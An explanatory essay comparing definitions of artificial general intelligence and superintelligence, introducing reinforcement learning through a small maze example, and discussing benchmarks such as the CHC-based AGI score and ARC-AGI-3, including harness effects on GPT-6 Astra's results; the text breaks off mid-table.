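# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: how they differ, and whether reinforcement learning makes a system general

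## The two terms and the basics of reinforcement learning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as a human. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means an AI system far more capable than humans in virtually all domains of interest. Writers on AI disagree about where either one begins, and many use the two terms interchangeably. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, is relevant because some researchers think it is general enough to cover any task.

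Three examples help explain the two terms. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it is useless outside arithmetic. An early chatbot, built on one of the first large language models (programs that learn from a huge body of text how to continue whatever text they receive), would attempt almost anything a user typed, such as a sonnet, a recipe, a summary of the French Revolution or a sum. It did much of this badly and often got sums wrong. The third system is hypothetical. It designs drugs, proves theorems and plans factories, and it does each of these better than the best research institute in the world could.

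Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does them compared with a stated group of people. The calculator has an extremely high level but almost no breadth, while the chatbot has great breadth but a low level. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article from September 2026, Musser similarly describes calculators as superhuman but narrow, and the first language models as general but barely articulate.

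The hypothetical machine is high on both counts and is roughly what researchers at Google DeepMind mean by superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They explicitly rule out AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an ASI because it is superhuman in only one domain, and the same reason rules out the calculator. The chatbot falls short of AGI on their definition, since a median human would beat it at too many things. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, thinks AGI arrived with language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He and the DeepMind researchers could agree on all the facts about the chatbot and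 still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they use the term differently.

### Where the terms come from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the current terms. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition specifies both breadth (all intellectual activities) and level (far above the cleverest individual). Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could in turn design better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

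The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, was worried that new technologies, mainly molecular manufacturing but also AI, would set off an arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any part of an industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He did not require these systems to be conscious. His examples of their uses range from managing a mine to planning a battle.

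The phrase "rival or surpass" puts human-level and superhuman systems under one name because Gubrud thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. A machine that matched human reasoning would not get tired, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without a twenty-year education. He also expected real systems to develop along odd paths and bypass human equivalence.

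At about the same time, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" the sense it now usually has. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the people who made it popular came up with it independently. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, says that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. He thought the working title, "Real AI", was too provocative. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he explained that narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General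 Intelligence". Goertzel did not like it much, but nobody offered anything better, and the book came out under that title in the mid-2000s. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel says he avoided it because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd label for a program like Deep Blue, which plays very strong chess, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also had reservations about "general", because no real system will be good at everything, though some are more general than others. In a technical paper he defined "generality of intelligence" separately from "degree of intelligence", which is close to the distinction between breadth and level.

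Common usage has not kept that distinction. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean either what he would call ASI or something about consciousness or a soul. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Marine Corps University's website, equates the two terms, defining "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in all relevant domains.

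### Reinforcement learning in one small maze

Imagine a maze with four squares and an exit. The only move from the Start is north, to a Fork. A Dead end is west of the Fork, and a Corridor is east of it. The exit is north of the Corridor.

A program has to get out of a maze with four squares. In reinforcement learning, the program is called the *agent* and the maze is its *environment*, which means whatever the agent acts on and receives information from. At each step the agent gets an *observation*. Here the observation is which sides of the current square are open, which is enough to tell the four squares apart. In a bigger maze, two squares might look identical, and the agent would have to remember how it got there. The agent picks an *action*, one of the four compass directions. The environment then returns a new observation and a *reward*, which is a single number. Suppose the reward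 is −1 for every move, including moves that bump into a wall.

The agent's goal is to maximize the *return*, the total reward over the whole run. Going north, east and north takes three moves and gives a return of −3. An agent that visits the Dead end first takes five moves and gets −5. If the environment or the agent's choices are partly random, the goal is to maximize the average return, called the *expected return*.

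A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. In this maze it fits in a small table:

| Square | Open sides | Best move | Return from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | north | north | −3 |
| Fork | south, east, west | east | −2 |
| Dead end | east | east | −3 |
| Corridor | west, north | north | −1 |

The agent has to work out this table from experience. One simple method is to keep, for each square and each move, an average of the returns that followed that move in past runs. At first the agent moves at random and the averages are poor. But at the Fork, a run that goes west can never do better than −4 from there (in, back, across, out), while a run that goes east can manage −2. After enough runs, the average for east is clearly higher, and the agent starts to prefer it. It still has to try other moves now and then. Otherwise, if its first few successful runs all happened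 to go west, it might settle on that route and never find the better one. The online forum LessWrong's short introduction to reinforcement learning lists this need to explore among the field's biggest problems.

Much depends on the reward, which the designer has to choose. Suppose the agent instead gets +1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. Now every run that ends at the exit has a return of exactly 1, whether it took three moves or five hundred, and the agent has no reason to hurry. The usual remedy, apart from charging for each move, is to discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

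$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here $G$ is the return and $R_1$, $R_2$ and so on are the rewards in the order they arrive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three-move route has a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the five-move route has a return of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, so the shorter route again has the higher return.

"Reinforcement learning" refers to both a kind of problem (find the behaviour that gets the most reward from this environment) and the methods people use on such problems. The two meanings are easy to confuse. We can state the problem of escaping a maze with a billion squares in the terms above, but the averaging method would be hopeless for solving it.

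### The learning algorithm and the trained policy

If someone bricks up the exit and opens a new one north of the Dead end, an agent that has stopped learning and only follows its table will still go north, east, then north into the bricks. It will repeat that last move for as long as the program runs. The averaging method can find the new route, which is north, west, north, without any change, but it has to be run again in the altered maze.

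The averaging method is a *learning algorithm*, a procedure that turns experience into a policy. The table is the policy it produced. The algorithm would work in any maze of modest size and in many other small problems, but the finished table works in only one maze. Someone who calls the system "general" therefore needs to say whether they mean the algorithm or the policy, because we can infer very little about how general a particular policy is from how general the algorithm is.

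The same confusion can arise with much larger systems. Genewein and colleagues address it when comparing language models with AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so they say the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure together, not with the finished model. Comparing AIXI with a trained model would require first giving AIXI the same training data.

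The line between training a policy and using it is less clear in practice than in the maze. A policy can be a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. If the network keeps track of what has happened so far, it can do some learning during a task, changing its behaviour while its parameters stay fixed. Still, a chatbot's behaviour is mostly the result of learning that happened earlier, in the company's data centres.

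### Pretraining, and reinforcement learning on top of it

The maze agent starts with an empty table, but reinforcement learning on a language model starts with a model that has already learned a lot. In *pretraining*, developers train the model to predict a very large body of data, mostly text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Agüera y Arcas argues, in Musser, that doing this well takes a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. The pretrained model then serves as the starting policy for reinforcement learning. The observation is the user's request plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. When the model works with tools, the environment also includes,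 for example, a web browser or a computer's file system. The reward often arrives only when the answer is complete. It may come from a program that checks a mathematical result or tests code, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The learning algorithm then makes the choices that led to well-rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. Genewein and colleagues describe the current paradigm as pretraining a large base model and then adding post-training, which includes this reinforcement learning, along with extra computation and supporting software when the model is in use.

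When a language model trained in this way is good at many things, it is not obvious how much of its ability comes from reinforcement learning and how much from its earlier training on text. That matters for the argument that any task can be posed as a reinforcement learning task, so a reinforcement learner is already general in some sense. Does being a reinforcement learner make a system general? And do AGI and superintelligence differ in the number of tasks they can do, how well they do them, or both?

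## Generality: doing many tasks, or being able to learn new ones

Suppose an engineer puts ten thousand finished programs behind a single menu, including one that plays chess, one that translates Finnish and one that reads X-rays. Then someone invents a card game and explains the rules. None of the programs can play it or learn to. A ten-year-old who hears the same rules will probably be playing properly by the third hand, even if she is bad at chess, knows no Finnish and can't read X-rays.

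The box has great breadth, and the child has adaptability, the ability to learn tasks nobody has prepared her for. People call a system "general" for either quality, but a system can have a great deal of one and none of the other.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort published definitions of AGI by whether the AI must be able to do tasks out of the box or be able to learn them. The definitions also differ over which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues think definitions based on learning have an obvious measure, the speed at which a system picks up a new task, while those based on doing require testers to keep adding benchmarks. That objection is fair if the list of tasks is open-ended, but testers can fix the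 list in advance, as psychologists have already done for humans.

### Breadth as a score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define an AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it from about a century of test results by statistically grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten domains from the theory, each worth 10 points, and report scores for two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

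| Domain | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
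| Long-term memory storage | Name someone you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

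The framework divides each domain into narrower abilities and assigns points to each. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, with half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest. The framework specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, and a person has to judge whether the system can do each task. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders could reach different totals.

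The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026. AI companies had released several stronger ones by then, so the 57% score no longer describes the best systems.

The total also depends heavily on the choice to add up the domain scores. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, and they say other weightings could be reasonable. Under their rule, the score roughly doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If each model were scored by its weakest domain instead, both would get 0, because neither could store new long-term memories. That rule is defensible, since Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine limited by its worst component, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but 0 on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *Definitional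 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes the definition to require parity with the well-educated adult across the full profile, so the 2025 systems fail it regardless of their totals.

A single score for general intelligence is easier to justify for people than for machines. People who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the statistical factor that explains this correlation. Because of the correlation, a short test of a person supports guesses about abilities the test leaves out. The scores of a machine that gets 10 out of 10 in mathematics and 0 out of 10 in memory storage don't support the same guesses. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the debate about AGI has gone on largely without reference to the psychological literature on general intelligence.

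The items that test adaptability most directly are memory storage, worth 10 points, and adaptation, worth one point, which goes to a system that can infer an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got none of these 11 points. A system could therefore score 89% without being able to retain anything new or learn a rule from feedback. It would be a lot like the box of programs, although language models, unlike the box, can at least follow instructions for a task they have never seen.

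Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, measure breadth more coarsely, in five degrees above a null value:

- G.1: the system masters one specific task and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related domains. AlphaGo is here.
- G.2: it masters a family of related tasks. Waymo's self-driving cars are here, because driving and navigation involve a bundle of connected skills.
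- G.3: it works across domains that draw on different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. Both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could also operate a computer, are here.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

A scale like this is more useful for telling AlphaGo from a chatbot than for telling one chatbot from another. The step from G.3 to G.4 also depends on how one counts domains. Counting law as one domain and each branch of engineering as another, for example, could change whether a system covers a majority of them.

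### Adaptability as efficient learning

Neither scale takes account of how a system came by its skills. For François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, that was the central question. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He proposed to measure what Goldfeder and colleagues quote as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, relative to three things. *Priors* are what the system has built in before it starts. *Experience* is the practice or data it gets. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the situations in the test differ from those it met in practice. In rough form, each task contributes

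$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence over the whole range is the average of these contributions.

Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new board game, one after fifty practice games and the other after fifty million. The first has a far smaller denominator. A program that came with a table of the best move in every position would need no practice, but its priors would be enormous and nothing in the test would be new to it, so its perfect play would add almost nothing to its score.

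This changes how to interpret a score like 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that companies will train on questions very similar to the test, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use new ones. For Chollet, such contamination is the extreme case of a problem that affects every score. A language model has read much of what people have written, so its skill in contract law, for example, could come from efficient learning or from vast exposure.

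It is hard to compare how efficiently humans and machines learn, because there is no known common scale for what a pretrained model already contains and what a human brain inherits. The practical workaround is to give both tasks that neither has seen and measure how much trial and error each needs.

### ARC-AGI-3

This is the idea behind ARC-AGI-3, a set of video-game-like puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that continues Chollet's work. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the test, then still in development, as meant to be easy for humans and hard for AI. Players would have to explore, plan, remember and work out their own goals.

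A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few available actions. The player gets no instructions about what the actions do, which object on the screen (if any) they control, or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), the foundation has released 25 games publicly. It keeps 55 more for its own evaluations and another 55 for competitions, so that developers can't train on them.

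The score compares the number of actions the player took with a human baseline, which comes from people playing the game for the first time. For a level with a human baseline of $h$ actions that a model completes in $a$ actions, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the level score as the square of the model's efficiency:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap of 115%. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that also needs 20 gets 100%, one that needs 40 gets 25%, and one that needs 200 gets 1%. Levels the model doesn't finish count for nothing, and later levels count for more. The score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

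The squaring makes very low scores hard to interpret. A model that finishes a game in ten times the human number of moves scores close to one that makes no progress. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also criticises the square for heavily penalising exploratory moves, which favours systems that analyse the screen at length before acting. Human players have to explore too, and the baseline includes their exploratory moves, so the comparison isn't biased against machines. But the score counts only moves in the game, so a program can do any amount of computation between moves without lowering its score. In that sense, ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet means by efficiency.

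People can solve every game in the test, but when the foundation released it in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. Scores then rose very quickly. By late July the foundation had verified a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, according to its page on that model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it on the non-public games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

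### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Both scores are for the same model. They differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the model each screen, passes its moves back to the game and determines how much of its earlier work it can still see. With the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, Astra could carry forward notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its internal reasoning from one move to the next and used *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using it. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

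Before Astra came out, OpenAI reported that these two features, retained reasoning and compaction, had tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, July 2026). Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The harness matters more than how much the model reasons. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. This result makes some sense on a test of learning, since most of what a player learns in an unfamiliar game is useful only if the player remembers it in later moves.

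TNW's headline goes too far, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, and tripling that gives about 23%, but Astra scored 62.7% in the same harness without the adapter. Most of the improvement over Sol seems to come from the model, and the adapter accounts for much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. TNW is right that the most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixes two different tests.

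The Standard harness is better for ranking models, but the adapter score seems more relevant to whether any existing system can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as a person, because human players can also remember what they were just thinking. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The foundation observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them.

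OpenAI and the foundation agree on most of this but differ on how significant it is. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% score as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. It also quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, describing Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch event. He suggested that in a few years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to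 Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

The foundation says that saturating ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. Like a player of these games, a new employee has to work out unwritten rules, but at work the rules may change, two managers may want different things, and there is no automatic signal that a task is complete.

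A second gap follows from how language models learn. Astra learned during a game without any change to its parameters, and it kept what it learned only as long as the harness stored it. Hendrycks and colleagues call arrangements like this "capability contortions", meaning the use of a strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is giving a model a very long text to read in place of a lasting memory, which they say breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that a system can learn quickly within one session, but it isn't evidence about whether playing today would make the system play better next week.

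### Are humans general?

The well-educated adult and the human action count both use people as the standard of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, think this is a mistake. They argue that evolution specialised humans for surviving in the physical world. Moravec's paradox is that it is much easier to program a computer to play chess than to make a machine walk, even though people find walking easier. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with programs that are not particularly difficult to write. Some animals are also far better than people at certain tasks, such as echolocation. On this view, humans feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

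The chess example shows only that humans reach a low limit at chess, which is a point about level of skill rather than generality. Carlsen and millions of others have learned the game although nothing in human evolution prepared them for it, which is, if anything, evidence of adaptability.

Their better argument is about the number of possible tasks. If a picture is made of 20 squares, each black or white, there are $2^{20}$ possible pictures, or about a million. There are $2^{2^{20}}$ possible rules for sorting those pictures into two groups, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise the answer for each of the million pictures. A person, or any machine with limited memory, could learn only a tiny fraction of the rules, so nothing is general if "general" means able to learn any task.

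LeCun argued publicly in December 2025 that human intelligence is not general. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is the more demanding standard, because it requires the ability to act well in every computable environment, which the Legg-Hutter score measures. Hassabis held that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

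The Turing-machine claim seems to be weak support for Hassabis's case. A laptop with unlimited time and memory can also run any computation, and nobody thinks this makes it generally intelligent. People differ from laptops in how much they can learn with limited time and data, which is an advantage on only some tasks.

A system can be general without being universal. We call a hospital general if it treats most of its patients' health problems, even though it doesn't treat horses. Similarly, "general" can describe a system that handles a wide range of the tasks that actually come up, which don't include sorting by patternless rules. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But that average weights every problem equally, so it is dominated by patternless problems,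 which far outnumber the rest. A learner that exploits regularities common to medicine, plumbing and card games can be good at all three while doing no better than chance on random rules.

Someone who takes this way out does have to say which tasks matter. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns that obligation into a definition. He measures the generality of an agent $A$ as

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

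Here $\tau$ is a task, $\mu$ is how likely each task is to come up, $B$ is the agent's budget of time, memory, data and other resources, and $\Pi$ is how well the agent does at the task within that budget. Generality is the agent's average performance over tasks drawn from $\mu$. For the box of ten thousand programs, it is close to perfect if $\mu$ covers only the tasks those programs handle, and close to zero if $\mu$ covers newly invented card games. Majumdar argues that without a specified $\mu$ and $B$, the statement that a system is an AGI is undefined, and so neither true nor false.

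He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI, but this can happen only if the system was already very close to the threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1 and one task in a thousand changes, the average can move by at most 0.001. A small change to every task, such as rewording each question, is more worrying because it could in principle make a brittle system fail all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues advise rephrasing test questions, which would check for this.

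Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. This definition favours the ability to learn new tasks over the number of tasks a system can already do, and it doesn't treat human abilities as the limit, which is a merit. But applying it still requires a list of the tasks that count as important, just as applying "general" requires a list of tasks. They criticise other definitions of AGI for covering less than the word "general" implies, which is largely an objection to vocabulary, as they partly concede. They reply that vocabulary matters when it names the goal of a whole field, since researchers who think humans are general may aim only to imitate them. That seems right as advice to researchers, but it doesn't show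 that an AI which can learn whatever people can learn would be narrow in any way that matters to the people working with it.

### The claim that AGI is already here

If generality doesn't require universality, existing systems may already have it. Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the arrival of language models, argued that they do in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They wrote that the language models of the time could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and, in some cases, handle images as well as text. They also stressed that users could instruct these models to do something new, sometimes with only a few examples in the prompt. This adaptability separates a language model from the box of programs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered the models general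 despite their many flaws, just as people still call the first general-purpose electronic computers general-purpose despite theirs.

Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft had made a more cautious claim about GPT-4 earlier that year. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* reported that it could solve novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In a 2026 *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. The strongest argument for this view is probably that critics hold machines to standards we don't apply to people. No individual is competent in every profession, and someone who can't form new long-term memories after a brain injury is still generally intelligent.

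The amnesia comparison also illustrates the critics' point, since a person with severe amnesia keeps their intelligence but would struggle to hold down most jobs. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd sets the bar at the point where employers would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job, and he says AI clearly hasn't reached it. Some reply that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right supporting software. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if the software doesn't exist yet, neither does the AGI. He was writing about models from before Astra. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 gives some support to the argument about software, since supporting software closed the gap there, but ARC-AGI-3 is very different from most jobs.

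Goldfeder and colleagues object to equating intelligence with language. They cite Steve Wozniak's proposal that a machine should be able to enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, a test every chatbot would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, exclude physical skills so that they can measure mental ability separately from physical ability.

Astra restarted the argument before a wider audience. On September 6 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims made for language models, replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, criticises Huang for giving no definition and Marcus for raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. Forrester calls Astra an early form of AGI because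 it can learn, collaborate and build tools. But its analysts accept that the learning they observed lasts only for a single session and that the collaboration is still unreliable, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports.

According to the same article, the AGI Society reviewed the published evidence and found it insufficient to call Astra an AGI. The Society separated measurements of Astra itself from results for earlier models, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. Astra may or may not have the untested abilities, and a single session with a new game can't settle the critics' longest-standing complaint, the lack of lasting memory.

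## Superintelligence: beyond which humans, and by how much

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which tentatively defines it as a mind whose abilities greatly exceed human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". In the same passage, quoted in *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), Bostrom adds that the definition applies regardless of how such a mind works or whether it is conscious. The definition also doesn't specify which tasks count, which humans set the standard, how large the margin must be, or how much time and what tools each side gets.

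The median person can't design an airliner at all, so a machine that produced a mediocre design would greatly exceed them. The best aerospace engineer can't do it alone either, because the job takes thousands of specialists. A machine could therefore beat each of those specialists at their own speciality and still do worse than the company that employs them. The company also has years to finish, plus wind tunnels and simulation software. Without those, it might lose to a machine it would otherwise beat.

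Some tasks leave no room to greatly exceed humans. A careful child already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, for example. The phrase "virtually all" presumably allows for such exceptions. But it might also allow a system to count as superintelligent if it were brilliant at everything except noticing when someone was lying to it, and that gap would matter a lot.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

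Bostrom's book describes three forms superintelligence could take. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. His example is a simulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they vastly outperform anything that exists now. A million copies of a competent biologist, each studying a different protein and sharing the results immediately, might qualify. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter. It might have ideas that are out of reach for people, just as a thousand chimpanzees with a thousand years would not prove that there are infinitely many primes.

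Speed and numbers are the easier advantages for software to gain, because developers can buy faster hardware and run more copies, as Genewein and colleagues point out. But neither guarantees high-quality thinking. A median human mind running ten thousand times faster would get through far more routine work, and it might still never prove a hard theorem.

### Ten thousand experts with 2010 technology

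Genewein and colleagues make all four choices explicit. Their ASI reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. Each group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, and works on a single problem for ten years with the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, available in 2010. The ASI also finishes about ten or more times faster.

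Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years, and the ASI has about one year to do better. If each copy of the ASI were only as good and as fast as one expert, it would need 200,000 copies just to match the group's labour, assuming the work could be divided perfectly. Comparing the ASI with a group also avoids having to decide what counts as one AI, since one ASI may run as millions of instances and comparing "one AI" with "one human" would not mean much.

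The date is there because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a machine that outperforms today's experts might not outperform their successors. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task, so nothing would ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues think people couldn't build one in ten years with 2010 technology. There is some historical support for this, since actual AI researchers, with better equipment every year, had got only as far as early large language models by 2020.

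The drawback of fixing the date is that the bar falls further behind what people can do as their tools improve. A system built in 2040 could meet the criterion and still lose to a company whose staff used the best tools of 2040. So "superintelligent" in this sense doesn't imply that people can no longer compete.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no date. Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does working with a large group of humans. This can be much harder than beating humans. For some years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, for example, strong players working with a chess program could still beat a program playing alone.

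They reject this definition partly because the bar could be far higher, especially if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They also think it invites the mistake of assuming that the system would no longer need people. Even if people had no thinking left to contribute, the system would still need them in order to make things they find useful. For example, a machine that designs perfect houses would still have to find out who will live in them. These are reasonable grounds for choosing the other definition, but the obsolescence test is better for determining when human experts stop adding anything to the work.

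### One system, several verdicts

In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, learn new skills, and transfer what it knows to new domains. He notes that no human has this kind of intelligence. For superintelligence, he requires a system to outperform collective human expertise, and as a "bare baseline" he suggests imagining many such AGIs running at 100 times human speed with excellent coordination.

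The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories called for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In an interview that year, Altman said a system would feel like superintelligence to him if it did better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and could also run the company better than he does.

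Suppose a laboratory builds a system that clearly beats the best living specialist at every cognitive task. It works at human speed and is so expensive that the laboratory can run only twenty copies.

| Bar | Whom the system must beat | Is it superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
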